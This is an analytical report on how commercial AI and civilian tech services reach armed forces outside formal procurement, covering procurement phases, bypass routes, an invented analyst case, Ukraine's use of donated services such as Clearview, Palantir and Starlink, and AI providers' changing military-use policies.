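# Commercial AI models in defence use without a separate procurement path

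## How a civilian AI product reaches a military without being procured for it

Companies build commercial AI models for many kinds of customer and offer them by subscription, through cloud services or as files to download. Armed forces, intelligence services and defence ministries use them to translate, summarise documents, write code and, in some cases, do work close to the planning of operations. Some states channel this use through an office with its own budget and test facilities for military AI. In other states, soldiers and officials use the same products on whatever terms the companies offer, and nobody has tested or approved those products for military use.

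ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat assistants that run on general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines such a model as one that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other firms can build into their own products. Researchers also use the term foundation models. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) says their military use is hard to follow because they can easily be switched from one field to another. A company can offer a language model for customer support, and an army can use the same model to analyse intelligence. Software trained only to spot cracks in turbine blades can't be reused in this way.

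Much military use of these models is decision support. The software sorts, translates, summarises or recommends, and a person formally makes the decision. The model can still influence that decision, because a commander who reads only its summary relies on the information it included.

Defence procurement is the process by which a military states a need, sets requirements, tests what suppliers offer, signs a contract and later evaluates the purchase. It is slow and often unpopular with the people waiting for it, but it makes specific officials responsible for asking most of the questions about a new tool.

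### What each procurement phase should produce

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides a typical procurement cycle into six phases. Each phase should leave a record that a later official or a court can examine.

1. Assessment of operational requirements should produce a stated need. Officials ask whether they need AI for the task at all, whether something simpler would do, and whether their forces could realistically use the tool within the law.
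2. Specification of technical requirements should produce demands that a tester can check and a lawyer can put in a contract, such as an acceptable error rate. Goussac and Boulanin warn that safeguards missing at this stage may be difficult to retrofit.
3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders should produce a comparison, with several suppliers answering the same questions.
4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection should produce test results that do not depend on the seller's word. The buyer needs its own experts for this, or outside evaluators it trusts.
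5. Contract and delivery management should settle what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures.
6. Review should produce a decision to keep the tool, change it or drop it. For American civilian agencies, Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, recommends periodic evaluations and criteria, set in advance, for ending a system's use.

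Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Lawyers can carry out this weapons review as part of procurement. Without a procurement, they may never learn that there is anything to review.

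There is a serious case for faster procurement. Planners conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and the US Air Force received its first aircraft in 2011, but representatives of the defence technology firms Palantir and Anduril told British MPs that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. The British defence ministry used to take 6.5 years on average to award a contract worth more than £20 million, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month procurement route for software, AI and off-the-shelf products.

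Procurement can be fast, at least in principle. Goussac and Boulanin count off-the-shelf purchase as an ordinary form of procurement and note that for software the six phases frequently overlap and repeat. A military that tests a commercial assistant on its own documents and writes a contract for the intended use has procured it. The Pentagon did at least part of this with ChatGPT. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its list of tools for unclassified work after months of security testing. By contrast, an official in another country can open an ordinary ChatGPT account in a few minutes.

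### Six routes that bypass the process

The simplest route is a personal account. An officer signs up for an assistant with a private email address, or opens it on a phone, and types in a work question. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls this "shadow AI", meaning technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the centre cited a finding that 71% of employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. The figure reportedly comes from Microsoft research on British employees in general, so it does not measure use by soldiers or intelligence officers, many of whom work on closed networks. The risk still applies to them, because a consumer service may store what people send it, or use it to improve the product, unless someone has set the privacy controls.

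A military can receive an AI assistant through a government-wide office software licence bought for other purposes. A finance or digital ministry buys word processing, email and spreadsheets for the whole civil service, and the defence ministry gets its share of the seats. The assistant is included in the bundle or added later. Purchasing rules can exempt this route entirely. Vought excludes any "common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded" and gives a word processor as an example. Officials are to consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that suggests the next phrase would likely be exempt, while one that people use mainly for its AI functions likely would not. A product's exempt status can therefore change as its users' habits change, without a new purchase to prompt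 another review.

A third route is a cloud contract. The military rents storage and computing power, the provider adds AI models to its list of services, and a military programmer can connect one to the unit's files. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, call such tools "commercially off the cloud". They examined which military applications someone could build from the standard language services on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They concluded that summarising and generating text were directly usable, and expected much the same of Amazon's and Google's clouds. They also had severe concerns about access to the service and operational security. The provider also keeps changing the product, so test results may describe a model that is replaced a few months later. Goussac and Boulanin point out that "AI as a service" undercuts the assumption that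 a buyer is getting a finished item it can measure against fixed requirements.

Integrators are companies that build another firm's model into their own product and sell the result to a military. The military often runs a procurement for the integrator's product, sometimes a thorough one, but not for the model inside it. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a video in which Palantir demonstrated its defence platform. Palantir had taken an open model with twenty billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, tuned it, and combined it with live battlefield data to describe the situation and suggest possible courses of action. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for use in conflict. A buyer may not know which model it is getting. CSIS recommends that larger suppliers to the British ministry disclose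 the models and third-party components inside their systems, and the countries in which these run, both when the contract is awarded and whenever something material changes. This was still only a recommendation in 2026, even though the ministry had an AI directive and an AI centre, which suggests that smaller buyers seldom get such a list.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, with no seller involved and without the provider seeing how it is used. Trusilo and Danks wrote in January 2024 that nothing could stop a contractor, a state agency or an armed group from building a system like Palantir's out of public models. The advantages over the cloud are that a military unit can keep its data in the building and the model changes only when the unit changes it. But no company owes the unit a correction, a warning or an explanation, and the unit has to supply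 all the expertise itself.

In the last route, an ally or a company donates a service, usually in an emergency, and the recipient puts it to use. In the first phase of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine bought and repurposed off-the-shelf commercial systems and also accepted donations from international partners, according to Goussac and Boulanin. The need in such cases is clear, but everything that would normally come between the need and the use tends to be missing, including any promise that the donor will keep the service running.

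The table shows which phases are skipped in the typical case. "Office work only" and "hosting only" mean that officials went through the phase for that purpose but skipped it for military use. Individual ministries will differ, and routes can combine. For example, a donated licence may run in a cloud, and an integrator may use an open-weight model.

| Route | Need | Requirements | Suppliers and tenders | Tests and selection | Contract and delivery | Review |
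|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped; consumer terms apply | Skipped |
| Government-wide office licence | Office work only | Office work only | Office work only | Office work only | Covers the suite, not the military use | Office work only |
| Model through a cloud contract | Hosting only | Hosting only | Hosting only | Hosting only | Covers the cloud service, not the military use | Hosting only |
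| Integrator's product | Done | Done for the product, often skipped for the model | Done for the product | Done for the product, often skipped for the model | Binds the integrator, seldom the model's provider | Done for the product |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped unless the unit runs its own | Skipped; a public licence applies | Skipped |
| Gift from an ally or company | Done in haste | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped or brief | Donor's terms apply | Skipped |

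The office and cloud routes are probably the hardest for an auditor to catch. Unlike a personal account, which leaves no paperwork, an office licence leaves a signed contract and perhaps a security report, and an auditor has to read them closely to see that neither concerns intelligence work.

### States without a defence AI programme

A defence AI programme has a budget for military AI, an office responsible for it, and a process for testing it. A state can reasonably be defined as lacking such a programme if its forces have access to AI but it has neither the office nor the testing process. A budget or a published strategy alone does not count as a programme.

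Britain has a full set of institutions and rules for overseeing and testing military AI. It has had a Defence AI Centre since 2021 and a directive on dependable AI since November 2024. Each command has a senior officer for responsible AI, and in November 2025 the centre began piloting the AI Model Arena, which tests models against the ministry's own benchmarks. But a government can endorse good practice without building any of this. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, count 32 states that had endorsed the American-led declaration as of 1 November 2023. Joint Base San Antonio, a US military installation, soon afterwards gave the number as 47. The declaration is not legally binding, but its endorsers agreed that military AI should have well-defined uses and undergo rigorous testing.

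Some states, such as Ukraine, fall in between. Its Brave1 initiative, which is state-led and started in April 2023, runs a marketplace where military units choose among more than 1,000 products. Goussac and Boulanin cite reports that these products undergo a legal and ethical review, but found few details about how the review works. Ukraine clearly has an office and money, but it is harder to judge from outside how much the testing covers.

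A programme may also leave some AI use uncovered. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the British ministry, answering a freedom of information request, said it keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. A British official using AI for this kind of office work may be in much the same position as a counterpart in a country with no programme.

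Much of the ambiguity about what counts as military AI comes from the distinction between support and operational use. Goussac and Boulanin reserve the term "military AI capability" for AI in activities directly related to planning, preparing and conducting operations: command and control, intelligence and surveillance, weapons, cyber and information operations. They exclude logistics, health services, policy development and personnel management because operational uses raise concerns under international law that most support uses do not. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped develop the declaration at the Pentagon, read the same phrase much more broadly, to include decision support "from the battlefield to the boardroom" as well as payroll, accounting and promotions.

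The wide reading covers the office assistant, but it also puts payroll software under the same heading as targeting tools. Steene and Jenks deal with this by asking for more rigorous tests where a failure would do more harm. The narrow reading keeps scarce testers on the systems most likely to get someone killed, but it depends on somebody noticing when a support tool starts doing operational work. With a general-purpose model, that change needs no new software. The same assistant can draft a leave request and then summarise an intelligence report. SIPRI's definition includes intelligence, so the second task is operational even though the office suite that contains the assistant is an administrative purchase. Procurement officials classify a product once, when they buy it, although its users can start using it for operational work at any time.

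Governments have recognised part of the problem. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the blueprint from a 2024 summit on military AI, lists decision-support systems for combat operations among the uses that deserve particular attention. Products labelled as such would presumably get that attention, but an assistant inside a word processor does not carry the label. Trusilo and Danks go further and call the boundary between civilian and military AI, on which current policies rely, "blurry, and perhaps non-existent".

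### An invented example: the office suite and the intelligence analyst

In 2024, a hypothetical ministry in a mid-sized country with no defence AI programme joins a government-wide contract for an office suite. The stated need is correspondence. The requirements cover file formats, security and price, several suppliers bid, and the purchase is conducted properly.

The first missed check comes at this stage and is understandable. Vought tells agencies to identify reasonably foreseeable uses before they buy, and to judge whether any of them is high-impact. High-impact uses include those where officials base decisions with significant effects on human life mainly on AI output. Nobody buying a word processor in 2024 would have foreseen its use for intelligence analysis. The ministry could still have asked for two clauses that Vought sets out for American agencies, one barring the supplier from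 training its public models on non-public government data and one requiring notice before it adds AI features.

In June 2026 the supplier adds an assistant through a routine update. Microsoft's rollout of its Copilot app is a close real parallel. In a notice last revised in June 2026, Microsoft (2025) told administrators that the app would install itself on Windows devices with the Microsoft 365 desktop programs between mid-June and mid-July unless they opted out. The notice included the line "No compliance considerations identified, review as appropriate for your organization." The rollout excluded customers in the European Economic Area, and devices on the slowest update schedule did not install the app automatically either, according to Microsoft's deployment guidance. Whether a defence ministry received the assistant could therefore depend on its location and on an update schedule that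 an administrator had chosen for other reasons.

The administrator in the invented ministry reads the notice and sees nothing that requires action, so a second check is missed. CSIS proposes that the British ministry reserve the full round of tests for material changes, such as a new field of use, and not require it for routine updates, such as retraining a model on fresh data for the same task. Adding an assistant to a program that had none would surely count as a material change. Vought also encourages agencies to require suppliers to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, and to return to the old one if the new one falls short. The invented ministry has no standards for the assistant that it could require the supplier to meet.

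In September an analyst in the intelligence branch has sixty field reports to get through. She pastes twelve into an AI assistant and asks for a one-page summary. The summary reads well, and she does the same the next day. She has some reason to trust it. When Johansson and Riihonen gave Copilot a mission report and a handbook to summarise, it performed well and kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. They also found that it gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day, and they wanted extensive testing before any military application. Their Copilot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than the analyst's, so neither result is much evidence of how hers will perform.

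The third missed check is a test on the analyst's own material, which is the only way to settle the matter. Vought requires agencies to run independent evaluations on data that they have chosen themselves, that the supplier cannot access, and that is as close as possible to what the system will handle in use. For the analyst, this might mean taking two hundred old reports and having a colleague count how often the summary leaves out a source's doubts. It would take perhaps two weeks. No one is responsible for running the test, because on paper the ministry has not acquired an intelligence tool.

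One of the twelve reports says that a source of unknown reliability has heard of rockets in a warehouse. The summary says that the warehouse holds rockets. A tired analyst passes this sentence on into the morning brief, and a planner uses it to put the building on a list of possible targets. The fourth missed check is approval of this particular use by someone senior enough to answer for it, along with training for the people who use the model and those who receive its output. Steene and Jenks explain that those who use military AI, or approve its use, need to understand its limits well enough to resist automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine's output without thinking. The planner cannot guard against this bias because nobody has mentioned that a model wrote the sentence.

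At the end of the year the contract manager reviews the suite. He reports on outages and unused licences and recommends renewal. He does not review the analyst's use, which would have been the fifth check, because he has never heard of that use and the contract gives him no reason to ask.

An American version of this ministry might have missed the same checks. Vought's requirements do not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that an agency acquires as part of a national security system, and the embedded-product exemption might have exempted the suite from the start. The June check would have been the easiest of the five missed checks to carry out. It needed an administrator with a standing instruction to keep new AI features switched off until somebody had tried them on the ministry's own work.

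## Ukraine from 2022: donated and commercial services in a war of survival

When Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Ukrainian officials had only days to decide which civilian technology to use in the war. Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues (2025) report in *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* that Ukraine's armed forces could not then manage essential intelligence tasks by themselves. Foreign companies offered help, and the government accepted nearly all of it. Bergengruen (2024), in *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab*, lists cloud and cyber services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, satellite terminals from Elon Musk, face recognition from Clearview AI, and many experimental drones, cameras and jamming kits. "In the beginning there was no process. There was chaos," Alex Bornyakov, the deputy digital minister, told Bergengruen.

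Few of these services were general-purpose models, and some were not AI. They reached the military mainly through donation and the cloud, routes that a chat assistant can also take. Ukraine is the best-documented case of what happens after services arrive this way.

### Moving the state's data abroad

Before the invasion, Ukrainian law required certain government data to stay on servers inside the country, where a missile could destroy them. Amazon says that parliament changed this a week before the invasion. Its cloud division was among the first to respond to Kyiv's call for help, and on the day of the invasion its staff met Ukrainian officials to plan how to move government data to the cloud. Within three days, Snowballs (rugged storage computers about the size of a suitcase) had reached Ukraine by way of Kraków. Engineers used them to copy the data and move it to Amazon's data centres.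 By the fourth month of the war, they had moved more than 10 petabytes from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies, among others.

The legal position was probably less clear than Amazon's account suggests. In December 2021 the law firm Baker McKenzie warned that a new law on public registers would prohibit processing Ukrainians' personal data abroad. Parliament planned to lift the ban through a law on cloud services, but that law was not due to take effect until six months after its adoption and publication. On 18 March 2022 parliament announced a further law, No. 7152, which lets state bodies run information systems and public registers on cloud servers abroad, according to the Verkhovna Rada's *Ukraine strengthens its cybersecurity under the martial law* (2022). The Snowballs had by then been in the country for almost three weeks, so some of the data may have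 been copied before the law allowed it.

Amazon does not say who paid. Bergengruen reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Starlink together committed hundreds of millions of dollars to Ukraine's defence.

The military use came a year later. Delta is a digital battlefield map that the defence ministry's innovation centre developed for Ukrainian commanders, and units use it to find the enemy. On 4 February 2023 the cabinet allowed the ministry to host it in a cloud outside Ukraine to protect it from missiles and cyberattacks, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces* reported. The argument for saving the land registry had been the same.

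The emergency arrangements have also lasted. A later resolution lets state registers remain in foreign data centres after the war, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services*. In December 2025 the cabinet extended a transitional period for public procurement of cloud services to the end of 2026. The American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine welcomed the extension in *Cabinet of Ministers Extended Transitional Period for Public Procurement of Cloud Services*. The ordinary rules for buying cloud services were apparently still not fully in force almost four years after the invasion.

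### Clearview AI: a free offer by letter

Clearview AI is a small American company whose software matches a photograph of a face against billions of images collected from the internet, including more than two billion from Russian social media. Days after the invasion, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to Ukrainian officials offering free access and training, according to Bergengruen's *Ukraine's 'Secret Weapon' Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*. The Japan Times (2022) reported that the defence ministry began using the software on 12 March 2022.

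Early on, Clearview created 200 accounts at five agencies, and officials ran just over 5,000 searches, according to *Seeing Through the Fog of War*, a digest of reporting by The New York Times. By November 2023, Bergengruen reported, more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies had run at least 350,000 searches, and Clearview still charged nothing. Officials used it to identify dead Russian soldiers, look for infiltrators at checkpoints, prosecute members of pro-Russian militias and trace 198 abducted children. One agency also mentioned using it on drug dealers.

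Ukrainian officials credit the software with identifying more than 230,000 Russians. There is no public count of how often it was wrong. Clearview advertises 99.85% accuracy, but that figure does not come from Ukrainian checkpoints, where lighting is poor and the person being checked may not be in the database. Albert Fox Cahn, director of a New York anti-surveillance group, warned that a mismatch could lead to civilian deaths, Security Affairs reported. Ton-That himself advised using the software only alongside other means of identification.

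### Palantir: free software for finding targets

Palantir built its business on data analysis for American security agencies, so its software was hardly civilian in the way an office suite is. But Palantir had not developed it for a military tender, and it too was donated to Ukraine. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, offered the software to President Zelensky in person in Kyiv in June 2022. When Bergengruen reported on the arrangement in early 2024, Ukraine had still paid nothing, and partner countries had contributed tens of millions of dollars towards Palantir's costs.

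The software combines satellite images, drone video, thermal images, radar and reports from people on the ground into one picture of an area. AI models then support decisions by suggesting which enemy positions to target and how. Officials pass the positions to commanders or decide on a strike.

Karp says Palantir is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Bienvenue and colleagues point out that independent verification is limited, and the company has an obvious interest in the claim. The relationship has deepened, though. According to LB.ua (2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, who was digital minister in 2022 and defence minister by May 2026, listed its results that month as detailed analysis of Russian air strikes, AI for processing intelligence, and AI for planning deep strikes.

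### Starlink: who paid, and who decided where it worked

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, carried drone video and artillery coordinates after Russian attacks on Ukraine's own networks. SpaceX at first described the terminals as donated. On 22 March 2022 its president said she did not think the United States had paid for any, but Quartz found that an official at USAID, the American aid agency, had approved a purchase of nearly $2 million four days earlier. SpaceX did donate 3,600 terminals. But according to company figures cited by the Belfer Center, governments and other outside funders had paid for about 85% of the roughly 20,000 terminals in Ukraine by that autumn.

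By the same figures, outside funders paid only about 30% of the cost of the internet connection, so SpaceX seems to have covered most of the monthly cost. In September 2022 it asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, at more than $120 million for the rest of the year and almost $400 million for the following twelve months. Musk changed course on 15 October in a post reproduced by Fortune (2022), promising to "just keep funding Ukraine govt for free". The Pentagon signed a contract in June 2023 and kept its cost and scope secret, according to Defense One (2023). By then, Ukraine's army had relied for sixteen months on a connection whose owner could change its mind about funding it.

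The owner also decided where the service worked. In 2022, Ukrainians preparing a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet thought Starlink coverage reached Crimea, found that it did not, and asked Musk to enable it for the attack. He refused. In September 2023 several news outlets, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, wrongly reported that Musk had ordered Starlink switched off near Crimea as the drones approached the fleet. Isaacson acknowledged that coverage had not been on, and Snopes (2023) traced the corrections. KTVZ reported that Isaacson later added that, according to Musk, the policy against such use was older than the attack and the Ukrainians had not known about it.

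Accounts differ on whether the service was ever active there. Musk said it never had been, but The Washington Post, in a correction quoted in Jalopnik's *Musk Turned Off Starlink In Crimea Before Ukraine Attack On Russia*, said he had disabled it before the attack began. Musk has cited both fear of escalation and American sanctions on Crimea as reasons for refusing.

A second episode is more serious, if the reporting is right. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a working service shut off in late September 2022, in areas including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order, according to the Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). SpaceX employees deactivated at least a hundred terminals, drones watching Russian troops went dark and artillery units struggled to aim, according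 to UNN's summary. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to encircle Russian positions at Beryslav. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) notes that SpaceX disputed the report. Ukraine retook the town that November, so any harm to the campaign was a delay and any deaths that resulted from it.

Musk declined to extend a service near Crimea, whereas around Kherson he allegedly withdrew one that soldiers were using. People often describe the two episodes as one.

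### Drones from the shop

Anyone could buy small drones, so Ukraine did not need a company to offer them. Volunteers, charities and army units bought camera quadcopters, many made by the Chinese company DJI, and used them to spot targets and drop grenades. DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its drones kept arriving through resellers.

Cheap drones partly made up for Ukraine's shortage of tanks and artillery, as Goussac and Boulanin explain, but they were easy to jam. Russian electronic warfare disrupts both satellite navigation and the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukraine turned to drones that use AI to carry out part of an attack without a pilot. Within a few years, consumer camera drones had become the starting point for weapons with some autonomy.

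### What a gift leaves out

A purchase begins with a written statement of what the buyer needs. Clearview's letter instead described a product, and Ukrainian agencies then found one use for it after another. Each new use seemed reasonable enough to the people involved, but no document set a limit that anyone could have used to check the move from identifying the dead to questioning living people.

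A buyer also tests a product before accepting it. The closest Clearview came to such a test was when Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, uploaded photographs of Russian soldiers and found the matches astonishing. This was sensible in March 2022 and gave good evidence that the software could find people. But it could not measure how often the software would name the wrong person when the right one was missing from the database, which is the error that matters at a checkpoint.

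A donor also does not guarantee service. Ton-That told The Record that he would probably not give Ukraine access if he thought officials would use the software "in a really bad way". Many people would welcome that judgement, but the decision was his, and Ukraine had no contract to hold him to.

Even a plain service description would have helped. The sea drones failed partly because their operators were wrong about where Starlink worked, and communications contracts ordinarily include a coverage map and a duty to give notice of changes. SpaceX might have refused to cover an attack on Crimea in any contract, but the Ukrainians would then have known before they launched.

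A user can still lose a paid service if someone else is the customer. Under the Pentagon's Starlink contract, Washington was the buyer and Ukraine the user. The risk in that arrangement became clear in March 2025, when the Trump administration, in a dispute with Kyiv over peace negotiations, paused intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on the US government system that supplied commercial satellite images, including those of the American company Maxar. The suspension was the government's decision, not Maxar's, because the government controlled the accounts. Washington agreed to lift the pause on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

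Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, argues from cases like these that a state which relies on foreign providers also depends on the providers' home government. Gupta mentions that Planet Labs withheld images of Iran in 2026 at the White House's request, and proposes contracts that bar providers from withdrawing service unilaterally during a conflict. Such a clause might have constrained Musk in 2022, but it would have done little in March 2025, when a government closed the accounts.

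### Brave1 and the turn to domestic production

By the summer of 2022 Bornyakov and his colleagues had concluded that they could not keep accepting whatever arrived. At a conference in Lugano that July, they began asking foreign companies to invest in Ukraine instead of donating. By early 2023 the appeal had brought in so many ideas from start-ups for winning the war that the state set up the Brave1 initiative to sort them. Brave1 had received more than 1,145 submissions by early 2024, and hundreds of the products were in battlefield tests, according to Fedorov's office.

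This provided much of what the gifts had lacked. A developer submits a product, Brave1 connects the developer with the military, and units try the product in combat conditions. Since Brave1's marketplace opened in 2025, units have also been able to order products themselves. Goussac and Boulanin cite a plan from January 2025 to give combat units $60 million a month for new drones. A unit that spends its own allocation has a strong reason not to reorder something that fails. Fast feedback matters because a technical advantage can disappear within months once the Russians find a countermeasure.

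Front-line feedback is a good test of whether a drone reaches its target, but a weaker test of whether software misidentifies civilians, because the unit may never learn of the error. Brave1's reported legal and ethical review may or may not catch such errors. In a 2024 white paper, the digital ministry said it did not intend to propose regulation of AI in defence, because rapid innovation was the priority.

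Brave1 Dataroom, launched in January 2026 (Lunden, 2026, *Palantir and Ukraine’s Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”*), allows more controlled testing. It gives Ukrainian developers who pass a security clearance access to curated visual and thermal images of aerial targets, such as the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Developers can train a model on this combat data and test it before a unit relies on it. The invented analyst's ministry had no such facility. By May, more than 100 companies were training over 80 models in the Dataroom, according to Fedorov.

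Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models* states that the Dataroom runs on Palantir's software. Palantir, which donated its services in 2022, thus supplies part of the infrastructure for the formal path that followed. Domestic drone production also depends on foreign suppliers. By mid-2025 Ukrainian firms made nearly all of the country's drones, but mostly from foreign components.

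Delta is Ukraine's strongest claim to independence. Bienvenue and colleagues see it as a way for Kyiv to keep direct control of command and control. It has passed an information security test, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* reports a defence minister's announcement that Delta would become the only channel for all data exchange in the armed forces. Ukraine owns the software, but since the 2023 decision the servers may be in another country.

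Language models are hard to find in this record. The Brave1 submissions included transcription software meant to decipher Russian military jargon, and Bienvenue and colleagues list Primer and Recorded Future, two American companies that analyse intelligence with AI, among Ukraine's suppliers. Fedorov's "AI solutions" for intelligence processing may include language models, but he does not specify the type in his published remarks. The Dataroom's first models recognise objects in images. Ukraine's experience therefore shows much more about how civilian services enter a war than about how well chat assistants perform in one.

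### Speed and control

The case for Ukraine's use of donated and commercial services in 2022 is strong. Fedorov said that moving to the cloud saved the government and the economy, according to the headline of Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). In a CNN report carried by KSL NewsRadio, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of a Washington think tank, said that without Starlink Ukrainian forces would often be "operating in the blind". Nobody was offering Ukraine a slower, properly tested version of these services, so the alternative that spring was to go without them.

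It is unclear how much territory or how many lives the services saved, and most of the testimony comes from people who supplied them or asked for them. Bill LaPlante, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, told a conference in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much". Bienvenue and colleagues find the strategic value of the data systems difficult to determine.

Bienvenue and colleagues also make the case against, arguing that companies with proprietary control of such systems become part of how a state makes military decisions, and that their commercial interests may diverge from the state's. The reported Kherson outage supports both sides. If drones and artillery faltered as soon as the connection dropped, Starlink had been very useful to Ukrainian troops, but one man in California could withdraw it.

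Ukraine was plainly right to accept Starlink in February 2022 with no written guarantee. It is more open to criticism for still having none when it planned operations that autumn. It may have had no power to avoid that risk, but it could at least have asked for a coverage map. Ukraine has bargained harder since. A senior Palantir executive told Bergengruen that Ukrainian officials now seemed to be telling the company it was lucky to be there.

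Ukraine could take that tone because it could offer companies 300,000 technology workers, battlefield data they wanted, and the chance to test products in a closely watched war. One investor said buyers at a European defence conference would look only at products tested in Ukraine. A smaller state in a less visible war would have much less to offer the same companies in return for the same services.

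## Providers rewrite their rules on military use, 2018 to 2026

In Ukraine, Clearview's chief executive decided what counted as misuse of his software. The large AI providers have put such judgements in usage policies, which users accept when they open an account. For a state that has negotiated nothing else, that policy is usually the provider's only statement on whether an army may use the product.

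Google and OpenAI have dropped bans on military work since 2018, and news coverage tends to describe the changes in providers' rules that way. But by December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly prohibited most military work on their ordinary products, while special agreements let chosen governments do a good deal of it. Whether these two companies permit military work now depends largely on who the customer is.

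### Google's list, 2018 to 2025

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which Google's software helped analyse drone video. Google listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

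The list limited what Google itself would build, not what its customers could do, so any limits on a foreign army that rented Google's cloud were in the cloud terms. Microsoft took a different position that October, when its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would keep supplying the American military and try to influence how it used AI by staying involved. Microsoft therefore had no comparable ban to remove later.

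On 4 February 2025 Google dropped the list. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited global competition over AI as a reason and wrote that democracies should lead its development. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. This promise is weaker than the old list because international law permits many weapons that the list would have excluded. Human Rights Watch said it was worrying for an industry leader to make this change and argued that it showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

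### OpenAI removes two words

Until January 2024, OpenAI banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". A new version of the policy, dated 10 January, left the phrase out, which The Intercept noticed two days later. OpenAI still banned uses such as weapons development, according to the news item *OpenAI is softening its stance on military use*. In the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI says it made the update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance" and does not mention the military.

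OpenAI told reporters that it had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, replied that the remaining language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it. She had a point, because an officer knows whether he is in the military but can't know whether a summary of a field report will harm anyone, since that depends on what other people do with it.

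### Anthropic and Meta write exceptions

In 2024, Anthropic kept its general policy but exempted some customers from parts of it. The company announced "contractual exceptions" for "carefully selected government agencies" in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as combating human trafficking, detecting covert influence or sabotage, and providing early warning of possible military activity. Anthropic said it made the exceptions to enable beneficial uses suited to each agency's mission and legal authority. The agencies were still subject to its restrictions on weapons, disinformation, censorship and domestic surveillance.

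Meta did something similar with Llama, its family of open-weight models. Llama's acceptable use policy has barred military, warfare and espionage uses since 2023. On 4 November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that American defence and national security agencies could use the models anyway, as could contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta soon extended this exception to Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and European Union institutions. Clegg argued that American open models would serve the security of the United States and its allies, and that it was better for American models to become the world standard than Chinese ones.

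Critics objected more to the military use of civilian models in general than to any one exception in a provider's rules. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* lists ChatGPT, Claude and Llama as products developed for civilians that companies are now repurposing for defence, and criticises "civilian data being weaponised without consent". No usage policy can resolve that complaint, because the model has been trained on the data before any customer signs up.

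### Agreements for some governments, rules for the rest

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Nation (2026) notes that the Pentagon disclosed little about the awards except that they were meant to exploit advances in generative AI. For American military users, the contracts became more important than the companies' public policies, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the limits in their contract.

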